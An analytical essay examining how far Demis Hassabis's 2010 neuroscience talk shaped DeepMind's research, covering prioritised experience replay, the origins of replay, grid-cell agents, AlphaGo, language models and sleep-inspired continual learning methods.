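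With the ranked version, DQN's score improved on 41 of 49 games. Its median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Double DQN, a stronger program, gained less. Its median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with the version based on error size, but only to 113% with the ranked version. Double DQN also learned about twice as fast. Choosing which memories to replay clearly helped, but part of DQN's larger gain came from starting with a weaker program.

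Unlike the talk's proposal, this method favours prediction error rather than reward. A large reward that the program fully expected has almost no error and gets a low priority, while an unexpected failure gets a high one. In their 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues wrongly describe the method as prioritising "highly rewarding events". Schaul and colleagues mention favouring high rewards only as another option that the neuroscience suggests may be useful. The confusion is understandable, because an unexpected reward also produces a large error. Hassabis and colleagues cite a study by Singer and Frank as evidence that the brain favours reward, while Schaul and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that it favours prediction error.

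The method also removes the skew that Hassabis valued. Favouring some memories distorts the program's estimates, so Schaul and colleagues multiplied each update by a weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

N is the number of stored memories and β sets the strength of the correction. With α and β both at 1, the last memory in the example gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others a weight of 2. The program draws the last memory five times as often but counts it a fifth as much each time, so on average the two cancel out. During training, β rises gradually from 0.4 or 0.5 to 1, so the correction is complete only at the end. Schaul and colleagues thought that some distortion early on would do little harm, because the program's behaviour is still changing then.

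The correction makes sense for DQN, which predicts average future rewards, because those averages depend on how often things really happen. Forming a concept may not require accurate frequencies. A child can learn what a fire is without knowing how common fires are. So the correction means that DeepMind's method used the skew mainly to speed up learning, but it doesn't show that Hassabis was wrong about the brain.

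### Where experience replay came from

According to the 2017 review, theories of how the brain's memory systems interact "directly inspired" experience replay. But the technique is older than much of the neuroscience. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had named it by 1991, when *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) compared three ways to speed up slow learning methods: experience replay, learning a model of the world to plan with, and learning from a teacher. The next year, Lin published a longer comparison that combined these methods with neural networks, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992).

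Lin's work came before Wilson and McNaughton's 1994 recordings and the 1995 theory, so he could not have taken the idea from either. He could have heard of Marr's proposal and some early recordings of reactivation, which were older. Wittkuhn and colleagues conclude that research on replay in neuroscience and machine learning has gone on "largely in parallel". They also compare Lin's method to reverse replay, in which an agent works backwards from a goal. Foster and Wilson reported reverse replay in rats 14 years after Lin's longer paper.

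DQN's history also suggests that its experience replay came from engineering. The 2013 preprint, which Hassabis did not co-author, credits Lin for experience replay, justifies it on statistical grounds and cites no neuroscience. It names neural fitted Q-learning, which also trained a network on a stored set of past steps, as perhaps the most similar earlier method. Martin Riedmiller, who published that method in 2005, co-authored the preprint. The references to the brain appeared in the 2015 *Nature* paper, which Hassabis and Kumaran co-authored.

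Neuroscience may still have influenced DeepMind's decision to use replay. Hassabis had recommended it in public three years before the preprint, and he ran the company. He may well have encouraged his researchers to try it, and a short technical paper might not mention that. But they could have developed DQN from Lin's and Riedmiller's work without any neuroscience, so "directly inspired" is too strong a claim about the technique's history.

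Replay better fits what Hassabis calls validation, because the evidence from rats gave DeepMind a reason to keep working on a method that engineers already had. This support wasn't fully independent, though, because the 1995 theory grew out of a problem with artificial networks.

There is stronger evidence that neuroscience influenced prioritised replay. Schaul and colleagues begin their review of earlier work with the rat studies and thank Kumaran for his comments. But the 2013 preprint had already suggested favouring the steps a program can learn most from, and compared this to prioritized sweeping, a planning method from 1993.

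### Concepts or steadier learning

DQN's replay is much simpler than the brain's, and the 2017 review calls its store of past steps "a very primitive hippocampus". DQN draws single steps, while place cells replay whole sequences. It also has no equivalent of sleep, since it trains on old steps while it plays, with one batch for every four new steps.

Some evidence suggests that DQN learned more than what the screen looked like. The *Nature* paper found that, in *Space Invaders*, the trained network sometimes grouped screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards, which is a kind of abstraction. But the paper didn't test whether replay was responsible, and training a network to predict reward would encourage such grouping even without replay.

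DQN also didn't carry what it learned from one game to another. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time, so learning about the ball and paddle in *Breakout* gave no head start on *Pong*. A person who has the concept of a ball can use it in both games. In these experiments, replay made DQN's learning steadier and more efficient, but there's little sign that it produced concepts.

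Part of the reason may be that DQN only replays what happened. Kurth-Nelson and Dabney call this "movie" replay and contrast it with "imagination" replay, in which a brain or program uses its knowledge of the world to construct new sequences. In 2019, they wrote that the large majority of deep reinforcement learning programs used movie replay because it is easy to build.

They also described an experiment by researchers from DeepMind, University College London and Oxford that tested for imagination replay in people. The researchers taught participants a rule about how a set of objects fitted together, showed them the objects in a scrambled order, and scanned their brains during five minutes of rest. In Kurth-Nelson and Dabney's illustration, someone comes home to find water on the floor, then a broken vase, then a guilty-looking dog. The participants' brains replayed the equivalent of dog,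 vase, water, the order that makes sense. Activity representing an object's general role, such as "spilled liquid", came just before activity representing the object itself.

This is the closest of these experiments to what Hassabis described in 2010, because it connects replay with abstract knowledge in humans. But the participants had learned the rule before they rested, so the experiment shows that abstract knowledge can shape replay, whereas Hassabis proposed that replay helps create that knowledge.

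## How much of DeepMind's later research followed the talk

Memory replay was Hassabis's main example in the talk, but the attendee's notes also list five other research targets: working memory, model-based and model-free learning, theory of mind, "top-down intention" and mirror neurons. The notes give little more than these names, so we can compare DeepMind's later work with Hassabis's topics but not with any detailed plans he had for them.

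### The targets in the notes

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it, as when someone adds two numbers without writing them down. Psychologists often describe it as a central controller that works with separate short-term stores. DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka introduced in 2014, is divided similarly. Its controller is a neural network that learns to read from and write to a separate table of numbers. The system learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting a list, from examples alone.

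Its successor, the differentiable neural computer, appeared in *Nature* in 2016, with Hassabis among the authors. After training on random networks of points, it could find the shortest route between two stations on the London Underground. On the easier task of following given directions through a network, it reached 98.8% accuracy by the last stage of its training. The best conventional memory network never got past the first stage, where its accuracy was 37%. Hassabis and his colleagues point out that critics had thought such problems needed symbols and were beyond neural networks.

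This is probably the closest match on the list, although psychology wasn't the only possible source of the design, since ordinary computers also separate the processor from memory. The design didn't catch on, and today's language models mostly hold recent information in their context window, the text they can take in at once.

The second target contrasts two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner remembers which actions have paid off, while a model-based learner works out how the world behaves and uses that to predict the results of its actions. If roadworks close someone's usual route to work, a model-based learner can pick another route at once, but a model-free learner has to get stuck a few times before it switches. DQN was model-free. Hassabis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such programs need a lot of experience and adapt badly when the value of an outcome changes.

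That same month, DeepMind researchers published imagination-augmented agents, which learn a model of their surroundings and use it to try out actions before taking them. The agents solved 85% of levels in *Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level impossible. A standard model-free program solved less than 60%. In 2019, MuZero matched DeepMind's best earlier program at Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules, and set a new record on Atari games. But its model predicts only what is needed to choose a move: the reward, the likely winner and the most promising actions. These predictions have little in common with the rich imagined scenes that Hassabis studied in amnesia patients, and MuZero's design comes mainly from earlier game-playing programs.

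Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and others at DeepMind built a network that learned from the movements of simple artificial agents on a small grid to predict what they would do next. They gave it a version of a test that developmental psychologists use with young children, in which the child must say where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. The network correctly predicted that an agent that hadn't seen the move would head for the object's old position. The study used no findings about brain circuits.

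"Top-down intention" is harder to match. Taken literally, it is closest to DeepMind's 2017 work on agents in which one part sets goals and another carries them out, an idea that goes back to a 1993 machine-learning paper. But the attendee may have misheard "attention", since "top-down attention" is a standard neuroscience term for deliberately focusing on something. If so, a much better match is a network DeepMind built in 2014, which processes an image in a series of glimpses and selects where to look next. Hassabis and colleagues present it as inspired by primate vision.

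Attention is also the central operation in transformers, though there it came from work on machine translation. Researchers wanted a network to look back at the relevant words of a sentence instead of compressing the whole sentence into one list of numbers.

Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. DeepMind has trained programs to imitate behavior, but none of its major systems seems to draw on mirror neurons. "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence," a 2017 review by Hassabis and colleagues, doesn't discuss them.

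DeepMind therefore worked on most of the list. This is fairly weak evidence that the talk guided its research, because almost any lab trying to build AGI would work on memory, planning and predicting other agents.

### The 2017 review

The 2017 review is the fullest written version of Hassabis's case. Hassabis and colleagues repeat the argument for searching near the brain, a design that works, and again set aside the physical details of neural circuits. They add that "biological plausibility is a guide, not a strict requirement", so an engineer can drop any feature of the brain that doesn't help.

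They also had seven years of examples to draw on. One is elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 DeepMind method for learning a new task without forgetting an old one. Neuroscientists had found that when a mouse learns something, some of its synapses grow and then become harder to change. The method does something similar to the numbers, or weights, in a neural network. After the network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising:

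L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the network's error on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on that weight. The number λ sets how strongly the network protects its old knowledge. If λ is 1 and two weights have F values of 10 and 0.1, moving the first by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0125. The network therefore learns task B mostly by changing weights that task A hardly uses. With this method, one network learned several Atari games in sequence, but it still scored below separate networks trained on one game each. The formula comes from statistics, so neuroscience supplied only the general idea.

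In a later review, Hassabis and colleagues write that neuroscience has rarely given AI complete solutions that engineers could copy, and has more often raised useful questions and offered initial leads. This is a weaker claim than the one Hassabis made in 2010, when he planned to find the brain's method for forming concepts and build it into a machine. The review reports little progress on that method, and no direct evidence that the mammalian brain has a code for abstract relations that stays the same whatever the objects involved.

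The review adds two ideas that weren't prominent in 2010. One is that AI can help explain the brain, for instance by suggesting how neurons might do something like backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight in a deep network. The other is "virtual brain analytics", in which researchers study an artificial network as a neuroscientist would a brain, by recording from single units or damaging parts of it.

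### Grid cells in an artificial agent

The review's best candidate for a code for concepts was the grid cell. As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. A 2016 brain-imaging study had found a similar signal in people thinking about birds that varied in neck and leg length, as if the people were moving through a space of possible birds. Hassabis and colleagues called this interesting but said it needed much more support.

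In 2018, Andrea Banino, Caswell Barry, Hassabis and others published a study in *Nature* that directly linked grid cells and AI. They trained a network to keep track of its position from its own speed and turns, as a rat can do in the dark. The network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the animal is facing. Of the 512 units in one of its layers, 129 developed grid-like firing patterns without being programmed to.

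The researchers then put the network into an agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent did better than an expert human player and took shortcuts when new doors opened. Silencing its most grid-like units reduced its performance more than silencing other units.

This looked like strong evidence that grid cells are a natural solution to navigation. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged that conclusion after training more than 11,000 networks on similar tasks. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid patterns. Whether the patterns appeared depended heavily on technical choices, especially the exact shape of the simulated place-cell activity that the networks had to reproduce. Ben Sorscher and others, who had built similar models, replied that their theory already predicted which choices would produce grids.

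The reply is fair but incomplete, because anyone proposing a theory that needs particular training targets still has to show that the brain uses them. The criticism matters less if the study is judged as engineering, since the agent did navigate well. But DeepMind's most successful later systems don't depend on grid cells.

### Vision and large datasets

Hassabis praised two vision models in 2010, HMAX and hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Jeff Hawkins based HTM on his theory of the neocortex. Two years later, a deep network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neither HMAX nor HTM became competitive with deep networks of this kind.

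AlexNet and HMAX both process an image in layers that detect increasingly complex features, an idea that comes from recordings of the visual cortex. They differed mainly in how they learned. In the standard version of HMAX, researchers fixed the first layer's filters in advance, collected more complex features from sample images, and trained only a classifier at the end. AlexNet used backpropagation to adjust every layer together on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The field kept the brain-like architecture but trained it with an algorithm that few neuroscientists in 2012 thought the brain could use.

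Geoffrey Hinton, who helped build AlexNet, said in a 2023 panel discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023) that neuroscience had also inspired two of the techniques AlexNet used. One was dropout, which switches off units at random during training, much as real neurons sometimes fail to fire. The other was a simpler rule for how strongly a unit responds to its input.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

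DeepMind's two most famous systems owe even less to neuroscience. The first AlphaGo learned from human games and then played against itself. Its successors started from random play. Hassabis described their training in a 2025 Cambridge lecture, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*. The program plays about 100,000 games against itself, and a new version learns from them to predict good moves and the likely winner. If the new version wins at least 55% of 100 games against the old one, it replaces it and plays the next batch. After 17 or 18 rounds, which take a day or less, the program is stronger than the world champion.

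During a game, the network's predictions guide a search through possible lines of play. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so the program can examine only a tiny share of them. Hassabis and colleagues count this kind of search as simulation-based planning, which people also do. But a human champion doesn't learn from millions of games in a day, and the search method came from computer science.

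In the lecture, Hassabis said DeepMind looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. None of these conditions refers to the brain. Protein folding met the first two well. An average protein could in theory take about 10^300 shapes. Data was scarcer. According to McDowell, Hassabis said at Stanford that researchers knew only about 150,000 of some 200 million protein structures when DeepMind took on the problem.

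He also compared AlphaFold's method to AlphaGo's guided search. This only loosely describes the 2020 version, because it predicts a structure more or less directly. That version relies heavily on comparing related proteins from different species, since parts that change together over evolution are often in contact. This is specialist knowledge from biology, unrelated to how people think.

### Language models

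Language models are a bigger problem for Hassabis's original case, because they acquired the conceptual knowledge that he had looked to neuroscience to explain. He accepted this at the CBMM panel, saying that researchers used to argue about how AI would form abstract concepts, perhaps through robots or simulated worlds, but "there is this other way to do it". He also said that leading AI systems were increasingly diverging from how the brain may work, and that he had realised this four or five years earlier as language models kept improving with size.

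He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. Without those fuels, people would somehow have had to jump straight to solar or nuclear power. The internet held far more information than he and others had appreciated, and AI companies could simply use it.

The comparison suggests a partial defence of the 2010 talk. People had already formed the concepts and written them down, so language models could learn them from text rather than form them from raw experience. How a brain gets from the sight of streets and buildings to the idea of a city is still a good scientific question. But Hassabis had presented the answer as something AGI researchers needed, and they made a great deal of progress without it.

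At the panel, he said neuroscience could still inspire work on memory, but "perhaps the peak of that has passed now". He thought the field's methods of analysis were now more useful, and wanted about 100 times as much research into what goes on inside AI systems.

Hinton went further, saying he had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work better, but "I no longer really believe that". Digital systems can run in many identical copies and store more knowledge in fewer connections than the brain. He suspected they were simply a better form of intelligence, one that needs too much energy for evolution to have produced it. He also thought people had exaggerated how little data the brain needs. A student learns a new task faster than an untrained network, but the student already knows a great deal. The gap is much smaller when the student is compared with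 a large language model, which also knows a great deal.

The computer scientist Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made a related argument in *Nature* in 2012, alongside Brooks and Hassabis. He wrote that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a processor, and that computers have practically unlimited memory, so they could rely on brute force and huge collections of examples. Mobileye's pedestrian detector had learned from millions of pictures.

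Shashua was right about data, and language models are an extreme case of what he described. He was less right about structure, where he contrasted the brain's parallel layers with the flat design of most computer systems. The systems that succeeded also have many layers and run on highly parallel chips. He also conceded that understanding the algorithms the brain uses to perform its tasks would let AI advance "in leaps and bounds".

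Some researchers still think AI needs neuroscience. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the panel that AI might have one, two or three big ideas left to borrow from the brain, but that picking them out from all the known facts takes great skill. In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, including Hawkins, Terry Sejnowski and two DeepMind researchers, argued that AI was still far behind animals at moving through and interacting with the physical world. They proposed testing whether artificial animals could match the abilities of real ones.

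This argument is stronger than pointing to past successes, because the history is disputed. In a 2024 review, the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman concluded that the brain had only loosely inspired AI researchers and that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

### Continual learning and sleep

In 2026, Hassabis returned to the idea of learning during sleep, now as a possible way to achieve continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training has finished. In February, at the Indian Institute of Science's *FIRESIDE CHAT*, he listed continual learning among the abilities that current systems lack. In April, in the Stebbings interview that Versolexis transcribed, he said nobody had yet worked out how to add new learning to a system that took months to train. He pointed to the brain's replay of memories during sleep and said "maybe we need something like that".

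Hassabis gave more detail later that month in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. Developers currently get around the problem by putting everything into the context window, which he compared to human working memory. People can hold about seven digits in mind, while a model can hold a million tokens, or small pieces of input. But a model that stores everything also stores wrong or unimportant information, and has to find what it needs among it. A million tokens also covers only about 20 minutes of live video. He estimated about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas.

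In the same interview, he said DQN had borrowed replay from neuroscience and "replayed successful trajectories" many times, but DQN chose which memories to replay at random. He also associated replay especially with REM sleep, but the evidence for replay in the hippocampus comes mostly from non-REM sleep.

Google researchers have been working on the same problem. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people who can't form new long-term memories. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context window, but it can't add what is in the window to what it learned in training. The researchers' design, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds, so that new information can pass from fast blocks to slow ones while the model is in use. They deliberately left an equivalent of sleep for later work.

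*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a sleep phase, during which the model takes in no new data. Before a faster-updating block overwrites what it holds, the model adds a few parameters to the next, slower block. It trains only these, so that the enlarged model gives the same answers as the old one, and then updates the fast block. If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slow one every 10,000, this happens ten times before the slow block updates.

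In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. It selects the most promising pieces, trains a separate copy of itself on each, and learns to write more of the kind that improved a copy's performance.

One experiment gave models passages to learn and then asked questions about them with the passages removed. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also learns to write its own training material.

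| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, and SEAL achieved most of that gain without a sleep stage. Consolidation alone added only two to four points over ordinary fine-tuning.

A different test gives better evidence for consolidation. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that weren't in their training data, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had learned, while one with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. But the models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show that the method would work in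 the largest systems.

The method also differs from the replay that Hassabis describes, because the model generates new material from what it knows instead of storing episodes and playing them back. This is closer to Kurth-Nelson and Dabney's "imagination" replay. The researchers cite the 2017 review among earlier work that took inspiration from sleep, but they work at Google Research and Cornell University rather than DeepMind. They made a version of the paper public in September 2025, before Hassabis's 2026 interviews, so those interviews can't have prompted the work.
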